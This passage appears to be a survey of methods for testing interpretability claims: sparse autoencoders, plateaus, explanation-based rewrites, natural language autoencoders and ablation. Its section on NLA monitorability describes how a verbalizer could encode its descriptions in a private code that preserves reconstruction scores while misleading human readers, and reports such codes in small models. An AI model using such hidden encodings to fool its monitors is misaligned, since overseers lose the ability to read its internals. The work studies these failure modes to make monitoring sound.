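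Newer SAE designs do less damage to the model's predictions. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) compares several designs by inserting their reconstructions into GPT-2 small. Its new design, Sparsemax, raised the prediction error less than the others on two collections of text. Some of the remaining error may come from features that the SAE never learned, which *Resurrecting the Salmon* calls "dark matter". In that case, a poor score would mean that the SAE's list of features is incomplete, and activations could still be sums of features.

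A good score doesn't show that the list of features is right, because a wrong list can also reconstruct activations well. Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial activations built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and added up about 20 of them for each activation. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. However, three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

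They also trained SAEs on real activations while restricting some of their parts to random values. The restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variation, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because in the version that came closest to ordinary SAEs, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. It could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. Explained variation also doesn't directly measure behaviour, as the comparison between the helix and PCA showed.

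### A dictionary made from known attributes

A fairer way to judge an SAE's list is to compare it with one that we already know to be relevant. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025), Makelov, Lange and Nanda made such a list for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. In the sentence about Mary and John, three attributes matter to the circuit: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John, the repeated name), and which of the two comes first. They rebuilt the activations of each attention head as

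activation = average + vector(indirect object is Mary) + vector(subject is John) + vector(indirect object comes first)

Each vector is the difference between two averages. For example, the vector for "indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences in which Mary is the indirect object, minus the average over all sentences. The vectors were computed from 20,000 sentences and checked on another 5,000.

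This built activation uses only three labels from a particular sentence. The vectors come from real activations, as the helix's directions did. The test also checks the claim that the attributes' vectors add up, with Mary contributing the same vector whoever the subject is and whichever name comes first. The dictionary has to cover about 100,000 possible combinations of the three attributes with one vector for each name in each role, plus two for the order.

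Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations of whole groups of heads at once, such as all the S-inhibition heads, and ran three tests:

1. **Sufficiency.** They inserted the built activations and divided the resulting logit difference by the intact model's, which was about 3.3.
2. **Necessity.** They removed the built part and kept only the average and the error. If the built part contains everything relevant, this should do as much damage as inserting the average alone.
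3. **Editing.** They subtracted the vector for one value of an attribute and added the vector for another, then compared the model's next word with its answer when they copied in the real activation from a sentence with the new value.

The necessity test can detect when the built part and the error contain the same information, which the sufficiency test misses. If either were enough for the task, as with an OR gate, the built activation would pass the sufficiency test even though the model could still do the task using the error. Suppose the logit difference is 3.3 in the intact model, 0.3 with the average, and 1.8 with the average plus the error. The error then retains half of the effect, and the necessity score is 0.5.

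The attribute dictionary did well on all three tests. In the paper's 2024 preprint, edits made with the dictionary led to the same next word as the copied activations more than 80% of the time. Edits to the subject's name are weak evidence, however, because in most of those cases the model gave the expected word without any edit. Makelov and colleagues also trained probes for the three attributes and found that an edit mostly changed the intended attribute and left the other two alone.

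Ordinary SAEs trained only on sentences from this task did well on sufficiency and necessity, but SAEs trained on general web text did not, presumably because such sentences are a tiny part of what they have to reconstruct.

Editing with an SAE is more complicated, since its features don't come with labels. Makelov and colleagues looked for the two changes, each removing or adding a feature, that would bring the activation closest to the real one from the altered sentence. An edit with the attribute dictionary also makes two changes, removing one vector and adding another. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE could easily pass the sufficiency test without separating the attributes. For example, an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could reconstruct every activation with one feature, but changing "Mary" to "Anna"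 would mean replacing the whole activation.

Ordinary task SAEs reconstructed activations well but were much worse at editing them than the attribute dictionary. Two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, came close to the dictionary's performance, especially when features were chosen without regard to whether they had a clear interpretation. The preprint has no results for these two designs, and its conclusions about SAEs in general are more pessimistic. In its tests of SAEs trained on web text, edits often had to change 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect, and some of these edits discarded almost the entire activation.

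Results on two other tasks were mixed. In a task about which years can follow a given year, swapping two SAE features produced the same prediction as the real activation 90% of the time, compared with 38% without the edit. In a small model trained on children's stories, changing up to eight features did not match the effect of the attribute vectors.

SAEs perform poorly partly because they preferentially capture whatever has the largest effect on the size of the activation. One name mover head (10.0) uses both the subject and indirect-object names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Its SAEs reliably found features for individual indirect objects but few for individual subjects, whose vectors are slightly smaller. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the indirect-object vectors, features for subjects began to appear. The SAEs also tended to split the order of the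 names, which has only two values, into ten or more features with no clear meaning.

Random features did much worse than trained ones in the editing test, which suggests that the trained features contain something useful. This conflicts with the results of Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on a different editing benchmark, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. The two experiments differ in model, task, SAE design and the number of features available, so the disagreement may be due to the benchmarks as much as to the SAEs. Each new test needs a random control, because the same score may not be equally good evidence on every task.

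### Keeping only the features that two runs share

Researchers can also apply the reconstruction test to part of the list of features. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), Qianli Wang, Yilong Wang and colleagues used it to study whether chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, draws on the same features as a direct answer. They had five models answer each question twice, once immediately and once after reasoning, and kept the questions where the two answers matched. Using the same SAE for both runs, they then selected the features that were active at the answer position in both.

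For the sufficiency test, they replaced the residual stream at the answer position of the direct run with a vector built from the shared features alone, leaving out the other active features and the SAE's error. They measured the probability of the original answer and used its probability with a vector of zeros as the baseline. As a control, they built the vector from the same number of features drawn at random from all those active in the direct run. The table gives averages over three sets of multiple-choice questions.

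| Model | Active features that are shared | Recovered by shared features | Recovered by random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57% | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64% | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51% | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 1.14 | 0.09 |

Overall, the shared features recovered 1.05 of the effect and random ones 0.45. But the result for Llama is nearly uninformative, because the random sets could include shared features. About 13 of Llama's 18 active features were shared, so a random set of 13 contained nine of them on average.

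The Qwen models provide much better evidence. In these models, a random set containing about half of the shared features recovered only a tenth of the effect. If a single feature had determined the answer, a random half would have included it half the time and recovered about half of the effect on average. The lower recovery suggests that several features have to be present together.

The zero baseline inflates the scores here too. Suppose the intact model gives its answer a probability of 0.6, and the model with zeros gives it 0. A vector that only made the model pick one of the four letters at random would raise the probability to 0.25, a recovered fraction of 0.42, without containing any information about the question. This may partly explain the results in Llama. When Qianli Wang and colleagues removed only the shared features that were active on at most 90% of questions, they saw between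 30% and 68% of the full effect in Llama, but all of it in the Qwen models.

Even in the Qwen models, the shared features might represent little more than the choice of answer. Both runs are about to produce the same letter, so they should share features for producing it. Qianli Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by identifying the features that are active when the model reads a letter on its own, and found that these made almost no difference. But reading "B" and being about to write "B" may well activate different features. The test therefore shows that the shared features are enough to produce the answer at that position, with the rest of the run intact, but not that the written reasoning describes how the model arrived at it.

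### Plateaus around real activations

A constructive test can also fail because the built vector is unlike those the later layers normally receive, so it matters how those layers respond to such vectors.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, gradually moved residual stream activations at an early layer of GPT-2 small away from their original values and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They found a plateau around real activations. In one example, the predictions hardly changed until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees. When they started instead from a random vector with the same average and pattern of variation as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

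They suggest that the plateaus come from error correction. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions can't keep them all at right angles, so each active feature slightly disturbs the others. Later layers would then need some way to filter out small disturbances. A random push spreads over thousands of features and changes each one only a little, so most of those changes would be small enough to filter out. Heimersheim also acknowledged another possible explanation, that GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors it never normally encounters.

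The same reasoning predicts that some directions are more sensitive than others. A push towards another real activation is concentrated in fewer features, so it should leave the plateau sooner than a random push. Heimersheim and Mendel also found this, but Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in the result, because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a flaw in the comparison. Moving from activation x towards activation y means adding y − x, which also removes some of x, and removing x has a large effect by itself. When Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, real and random directions had nearly the same effect.

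This correction also makes the errors in SAE reconstructions look less unusual. Gurnee reported earlier in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions far more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. His random directions treated all dimensions alike, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. When Lee and Heimersheim used random directions that follow the real pattern of variation, the effects were generally similar to those of SAE reconstructions, although this varied by layer. Much of the damage may therefore be what any realistic displacement of that size would cause.

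### Synthetic sums of SAE features

If real activations are just sums of SAE features, then other sums of the same kind ought to behave like real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues put this to the test by building activations in three ways. Each time, they started from a real activation, kept the strengths of its active features, and replaced the features themselves:

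- with features chosen at random;
- with features that are active about as often as the originals;
- with features that also form similar angles, so that each has the same cosine similarity to the strongest new feature as the original had to the strongest old one.

They then pushed 1,000 real activations towards each kind of target in 100 small steps and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed most sharply. The sharpest change came at step 41 on average when the targets were other real activations. The table also shows a second version, in which step 100 lands exactly on the target, however far away it is.

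| Target | Sharpest change, steps of fixed length | Sharpest change, steps scaled to the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 51.7 |
| Features matched for frequency and angle | 43.5 | 55.7 |
| Features matched for frequency | 49.9 | 57.1 |
| Random features | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| Random vector with realistic variation | 52.5 | 64.9 |

When the steps had a fixed length, arbitrary sums of features behaved much like random vectors. Only the sums with matching frequencies and angles came close to behaving like real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the relations between features matter, and that a real activation isn't a "bag" of features in any combination.

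The second column weakens this conclusion. When distance plays no role, random features do about as well as the matched ones. The matched sums were closer to the starting point, partly because their strongest feature had to have a cosine similarity of about 0.42 with the original's, and a closer target has an effect sooner. In both columns, though, sums of SAE features resemble real activations more than random vectors do.

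None of the sums had the plateaus of real activations. When Giglemiani and colleagues pushed a built activation in a random direction, the final layer responded much sooner than it did for a real one. The best sums did about as well as random vectors on this test. The SAE's own error explained little of the difference, so an activation can have plausible features at plausible strengths and still be off-distribution.

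*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes how synthetic activations change in later layers. Each layer changes an activation's length, and this growth is modest near real activations but high in the surrounding regions. Synthetic activations grow abnormally at first, but their growth approaches the normal pattern over successive layers, as if the network were correcting them.

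This makes both success and failure in a constructive test harder to interpret. After a failure, researchers can move the real activation by the same distance in a realistic random direction. If that does equal damage, the failure is little evidence against the hypothesis. They can also edit only part of the activation, or keep each feature within its ordinary range of values.

A built vector can pass the test and still be slightly wrong. On a plateau, many slightly different vectors lead to the same output, and later layers may correct some of the differences. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures a plateau by rotating an activation without changing its length and recording the smallest angle that produces a response of a fixed size. It also reports that plateaus are more pronounced when the response is measured further downstream. A test that checks only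 the final answer is therefore the least sensitive to small errors in the formula.

### Simplified activations on new data

A built activation can also pass a test on the inputs the researcher chose and fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences like "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The first layer computes each bracket's nesting depth, and the second uses the depths to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

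Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries in the second layer, which determine where its attention goes. In one version, they kept only the few directions along which these vectors varied most on 1,000 training sequences. With four dimensions, the simplified model gave the same prediction as the full model almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the full model was still nearly perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. A version with eight dimensions failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the full model handled correctly. Replacing each key and query with the centre of the nearest cluster led to similar failures.

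The simplified vectors captured coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was usually enough on familiar sequences. Someone who tested only familiar sequences would have concluded that four dimensions explain how the second layer finds the matching bracket, and would have underestimated how well the model handles new sequences.

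Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the bracket with the highest score, the simplified model matched the full one on new arrangements. On deeper nesting, it was slightly more accurate than the full model, whose attention had begun to spread to other brackets. The simplified model follows the algorithm a person would write down, so it leaves out some of the full model's mistakes.

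They found similar gaps in models trained only on Java functions to predict the next character. Simplified versions matched the full model's predictions less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages.

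Holding out examples at random doesn't protect against this, because they resemble the ones used in the fit. The helix worked for held-out numbers below 100, for example, but that doesn't show the same formula works for 250. A stronger test would hold out a whole kind of input, such as longer numbers or deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification on more varied data might close some of the gaps, but a feature the model rarely needs may account for too little of the variation to be kept. The SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on general web text had this problem. They were trained on far more varied text than the task SAEs, but were worse at reconstructing what GPT-2 small needs to choose between two names.

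## Building activations from written explanations

In the reconstruction test, an SAE takes the feature strengths from the real activation. The test is much harder if the strengths have to come from a written description. We describe in an English sentence what a neuron or feature responds to, then give that sentence and the input text to a reader who can't see the activation. If the sentence explains the neuron or feature, the reader should be able to predict roughly how active it is. We can then put the prediction into the model in place of the real value.

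### Simulating a neuron from its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced this test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 the passages that most activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and asked for a short explanation. A simulator, also GPT-4, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token of a new passage.

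To score an explanation, they put the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

Here D(simulated) is the change in the probabilities when the simulated activations replace the real ones, and D(average) is the change when the neuron stays at its average value. If the average causes a change of 0.010 and the simulation a change of 0.004, the score is 0.6. This score is the recovered fraction again, with the neuron's average as the broken baseline.

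These substitutions take a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in. Unlike substitution, correlation ignores errors of scale. Predictions that are all ten times too high still correlate perfectly with the real values, but they would be badly wrong inside the model without rescaling.

Even so, few explanations scored well. According to OpenAI's summary under the same title, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. That is about 0.3%, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

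An explanation can also score well despite being too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers every case in which the feature is active, but also many in which it isn't, and scoring by simulation tends to favour such broad explanations. For a single neuron, this results in an occasional false activation, but the false activations accumulate if explanations replace a whole layer.

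### Rewriting one layer in English

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to replace a whole layer. They chose the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Because features are usually easier to describe than neurons, they first trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, where an SAE would reconstruct a single activation. Theirs computes

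output = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W₃x + b₂

where x is the MLP's input. The expression in brackets gives 32,768 numbers, one for each latent, which is the transcoder's equivalent of a feature. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. W₃ is a direct path from input to output that makes the imitation more accurate.

A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent from passages in which the latent was active. Llama 3 8B then replaced the encoder. It read each latent's explanation and a passage, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the latent should be at the last token. Paulo and Belrose averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. For 10,000 passages, this took about 328 million predictions.

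Llama predicted high activations far too often, so they applied quantile normalisation. This keeps each latent's predictions in the same order but changes their values to match the distribution of the latent's real activations. If a latent is actually active on one token in 1,000, only the top thousandth of its predictions stay above zero. They then kept the 32 largest predictions at each token and passed them to the rest of the transcoder.

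Paulo and Belrose compared the results with earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through its training.

| What stands in for the MLP | Prediction error matches Pythia after |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real latents | 25% of training |
| Transcoder with all latents predicted from explanations | 10–15% of training |
| Zeros | About the same |
| Predicted latents without quantile normalisation | Almost no training |

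So using all 32,768 explanations together worked hardly better than switching the MLP off. The same experiment with an SAE on the residual stream gave similar results, although there the SAE alone had already reduced the model's performance to the level it had reached after about 10% of its training.

The main reason is that only 32 latents are active at any token, while 32,736 are inactive. A reader's specificity is the share of inactive latents that it correctly marks as inactive. A reader with 99% specificity wrongly marks 1% of them as active, which adds about 327 false activations to the 32 true ones. The table is calculated for a reader that finds all 32 true ones.

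| Specificity | False activations per token | Share of predicted activations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of around 80%. Normalisation removes most of the false activations, but it also sets many correctly predicted activations to zero.

Detection scoring, a common way of grading explanations, makes this problem hard to see. A model reads the explanation and decides which passages activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose used 100 passages that activate it and 100 that don't. An explanation that catches every active passage and has a specificity of 99% would get 99.5% of these right. But inside the model, inactive cases outnumber active ones by about 1,000 to one, so more than nine in ten of the activations predicted from the explanation would be false.

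Explanations with higher detection scores had better specificity and sensitivity. But when Paulo and Belrose replaced just the latents with the best scores, the model did only slightly better than with those latents switched off. When they chose latents at random, it did worse.

The test depends on the reader and the normalisation as well as the explanations, so the failure can't be attributed to the explanations alone. Paulo and Belrose were limited to 10,000 predictions per latent for the normalisation, and the average latent is active on one token in 1,024, so only about ten of those predictions should have been above zero. In a variant that used the empirical distribution of activations as the target, the rewritten model did better than using zeros. A stronger reader than Llama 3 8B might also help, but it couldn't recover a distinction that the explanation leaves out.

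### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in one short text instead of using a sentence for each feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It uses two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word's vector and writes a description made up of four or five snippets. The reconstructor receives only this description and turns it back into an activation.

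They train the two together to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the real activation scaled to length 1, V(h) is the verbalizer's text, and R(V(h)) is the activation rebuilt from that text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer's output degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from this style.

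They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. In three Claude models, it was around 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. As with SAEs, this score measures how close the reconstruction is to the original activation, not whether the model behaves the same way when the reconstruction is used in its place.

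The descriptions also contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, gives an example. For a prompt that asks for a rhyming couplet about a carrot, one description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur in the descriptions and try to confirm these by other methods.

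### Putting the rebuilt activation into the model

The couplet prompt gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentions a rabbit. To test whether this reflects a plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the real activation h at the line break:

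Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

new activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the edit relative to the activation. At about α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

This is only a partial edit, so h still supplies whatever the description leaves out, and any error the two reconstructions share cancels in the subtraction. The added vector is also half as long as the activation, and such a large change may explain some of the odd lines.

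Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the harder test of replacing h completely with the activation rebuilt from the edited text and scaled to the original length. In Opus 4.6, the replacement did not change the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, the replacement consistently produced "mouse".

The result in Haiku is the clearest success for an activation built from ordinary prose, because the text supplied everything at that layer and token. The result in Opus is harder to interpret. The rebuilt activation may lack the information Opus uses to choose the rhyme, or Opus may also store its plan at other layers or tokens, in which case replacing one activation would make no difference. Inserting an activation rebuilt from an unrelated text would help distinguish these possibilities. If Opus still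 produced "rabbit", the activation at this point would not matter much for the rhyme.

Since the edited text repeats the word "mouse" many times, the rebuilt activation might just promote that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that it would be rewarded for even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one system prompt token and added the resulting difference in the rebuilt activation to the original activation at that token. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit, even though the edit never mentioned which number to choose. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers changes with small details of the prompt.

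Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about its reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading, in which the added vector works much like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the model's response would show that the reconstructor can write such an instruction into the activation, but not whether the original activation held a belief, a copy of the instruction or a tendency towards one kind of answer.

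### Why a false description can reconstruct well

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the source text gives a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description calls him Kristopher Ellis, then gives his last name as Scott Gellell and his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but two of them resemble "Grizzell", and the description conveys that the text is revealing someone's real name.

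Lek and colleagues checked the claims in descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that between 76% and 93% were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a language model given only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. An unsupported claim may still be true of the activation, since a model may represent something it predicts will come next. But this doesn't explain a wrong name where the text has just given the right one.

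Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs on three open models and found that the descriptions became more informative but less reliable as training went on. The share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found it roughly flat. To measure how informative the descriptions were, they compared each text's description with the description of a very similar text that called for a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Early in training, having the right description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable, and a few hundred steps later, about three to eleven times as probable.

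Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026), explains how a text can be informative even when it is wrong. The text only has to put the reconstructor, itself a version of the same model, into a similar internal state, not describe the activation. For a problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, Chalnev's system described Sarah giving away marbles. A sentence about either leaves a language model in much the same state. When Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions, the nearest real activation was the original 95.7% of the time.

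Reconstruction therefore tests whether a text gives a particular reconstructor enough information to identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that says the state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of "sorry" is enough to identify the activation, the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. To test that claim, researchers would have to change the activation and see whether the model became blunter.

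The reconstructor doesn't even have to use words in their ordinary sense. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the score can't detect a consistent change of meanings. Let π be a rule that turns every text into a different one and can be undone, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. Suppose that the verbalizer applies π to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes it before reading. Then

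R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The rebuilt activation and every score based on it stay the same, but a person who reads the text will now think the model is planning to write about a mouse.

Most of the evidence suggests that real NLAs don't develop private codes like this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the explained variance fell only slightly. Denamganaï took descriptions from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and gave them to a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs. This reconstructor was no worse than the original at telling true accounts of a conversation from false ones. With the NLA for Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor had some advantage.

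Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did find private codes in small models trained on artificial texts whose true content was known. The codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. The reconstructor depended on certain false statements. When Dingeto replaced it with an independently trained one, most of this dependence disappeared, while the dependence on true statements remained. Researchers can therefore check a released NLA by giving its descriptions to a reconstructor that never trained with its verbalizer.

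Dingeto found a different problem in the released NLA for Qwen. He replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The 2% is a lower bound, because the method also missed most of the topics Dingeto knew were in the activation. Paraphrasing did little harm, but hiding the content words ruined the reconstruction. The score seems to depend mainly on whether the description gets the general subject right, which it can do with nearly all its details wrong.

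The starting summaries matter for the same reason. Denamganaï describes an independent robustness study by Zhang and Turner in which an NLA that started from implausible descriptions reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard one, even though only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. The reconstruction scores alone therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one NLA to the other. Lek and colleagues add that the standard NLA's claims also became less plausible during training.

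Denamganaï tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions by having a language model judge choose between a true account of a conversation and fluent alternatives with one or two details changed. Given the NLA's description as evidence, the judge closed 12% of the gap between uninformed and perfect choices for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. Given the conversation itself, it closed 92 to 100%. Another experiment tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. So a description can omit information that is readable in the activation, as well as add details that aren't there.

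More training doesn't reliably fix this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 training steps. In the first 100 steps, the descriptions became much better at revealing when a book was written and what method the model might be using on a maths problem. After that, they became worse at both, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces this information with details that are more useful to the reconstructor.

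They had more success with a direct reward for accuracy. For 50 further steps, a language model checked the claims against the source text, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, with little drawback except that they were less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activation. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Checking against the source text can correct errors such as invented names, but not claims about the model's own processing, such as a plan to rhyme with "rabbit".

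## Removing parts of the model

Researchers build activations to test claims about what an activation contains. A circuit is mostly a claim about which parts of the model perform a computation, and researchers usually test it by ablation. Ablation can't show that a head carries a helix or a person's name, because the activation it substitutes isn't built from the hypothesis. But it can show whether the model still works without the head, or with only that head and a few others.

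### What to put in the gap

Later layers need a vector of the right size, so removing a component always means replacing its output. The replacement determines what the test measures.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Does the behaviour need this component to output anything at all? |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of inputs | Does it need the information that varies across that set? |
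| Resampling | The component's output on another input, drawn at random | Does it need this output to fit the current input? |
| Optimal | The constant vector that does the least damage on the task | How well can the model do if this component tells it nothing about the current input? |

Zero and mean ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. Suppose component A outputs 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half, component B always outputs 3, and a later neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 10). The neuron's normal value is 2 or 4. If we set A to zero, the neuron computes ReLU(−7) = 0, so it is always off. If we set A to its average of 10, the neuron's value is always 3. If the behaviour only requires the neuron to be on, zero ablation breaks the behaviour but mean ablation doesn't. Both results are correct, because the neuron relies on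 A's steady contribution of about 10, but the behaviour doesn't depend on the difference between 9 and 11.

The average squared error in the neuron's value is 10 with zeros, 2 with resampling and 1 with the mean. Resampling does worse than the mean because it inserts the wrong one of A's two values half the time. In this example, A's mean of 10 is also the optimal constant replacement.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the fourth method to separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm the replacement itself does, which may make later layers treat the input as a different input or conflict with the remaining activations. For example, in a sentence about Mary and John, a resampled head might raise the score of "Tom".

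None of the four replacements depends on the current input, so any extra damage the other three do compared with optimal ablation must be spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage the usual methods measure here therefore comes from the replacement itself. However, Li and Janson fit the optimal ablation constant to the task, so it can supply anything that all the task's inputs have in common, such as the fact that a name is repeated.

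### Removing the circuit or everything else

Researchers test whether the named part is necessary by removing it and leaving the rest of the model running, and whether it is sufficient by keeping it and removing everything else.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, did both with ESM2-8M, a small six-layer transformer trained on protein sequences. Proteins typically begin with the amino acid methionine. When the researchers masked the first position, the model predicted methionine for 57 of 63 sequences, even though many of them were shuffled or random. Setting one attention head in the last layer to zero at the masked position broke the prediction in about 65% of sequences.

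They then kept only selected heads at that position. The model produced methionine in 5% of sequences with only the last-layer head, in 50% with only a first-layer head, and in all of them with both. This pair was sufficient only because the rest of the model was still running at every other position. When they kept only the attention in the first and last layers and set everything else to zero at all positions, the model no longer predicted methionine for any sequence. The circuit also needed several early MLPs.

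With those MLPs included, the isolated circuit predicted methionine at the start every time. But it also predicted methionine at 41% of masked positions inside the sequence, where the full model never predicted it. The circuit is therefore sufficient to predict methionine at the start, but not to restrict that prediction to the start.

Jedryszek and Crook conclude that other circuits normally outweigh this one inside the sequence. An experiment without ablation supports the idea that circuits compete. They followed the masked first position with a growing chain of alanine, another amino acid. Alanine's score rose until it overtook methionine's after nine or ten residues, while methionine's score hardly changed. A test using only first positions would have missed the circuit's false predictions, so a keep-only test should include inputs on which the behaviour ought to be absent.

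### The indirect object circuit on its own

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the indirect object task in the same way, but with averages instead of zeros. They kept each of the 26 heads only at the tokens where it is supposed to act, which amounts to 1.1% of all combinations of head and token. They replaced the other head outputs with averages over three-name sentences that followed the same template. They then applied three criteria, where F is the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit:

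- **Faithfulness.** F(C) should be close to F(M).
- **Completeness.** The two should stay close when we remove the same set of heads K from both, whichever heads from the circuit K contains.
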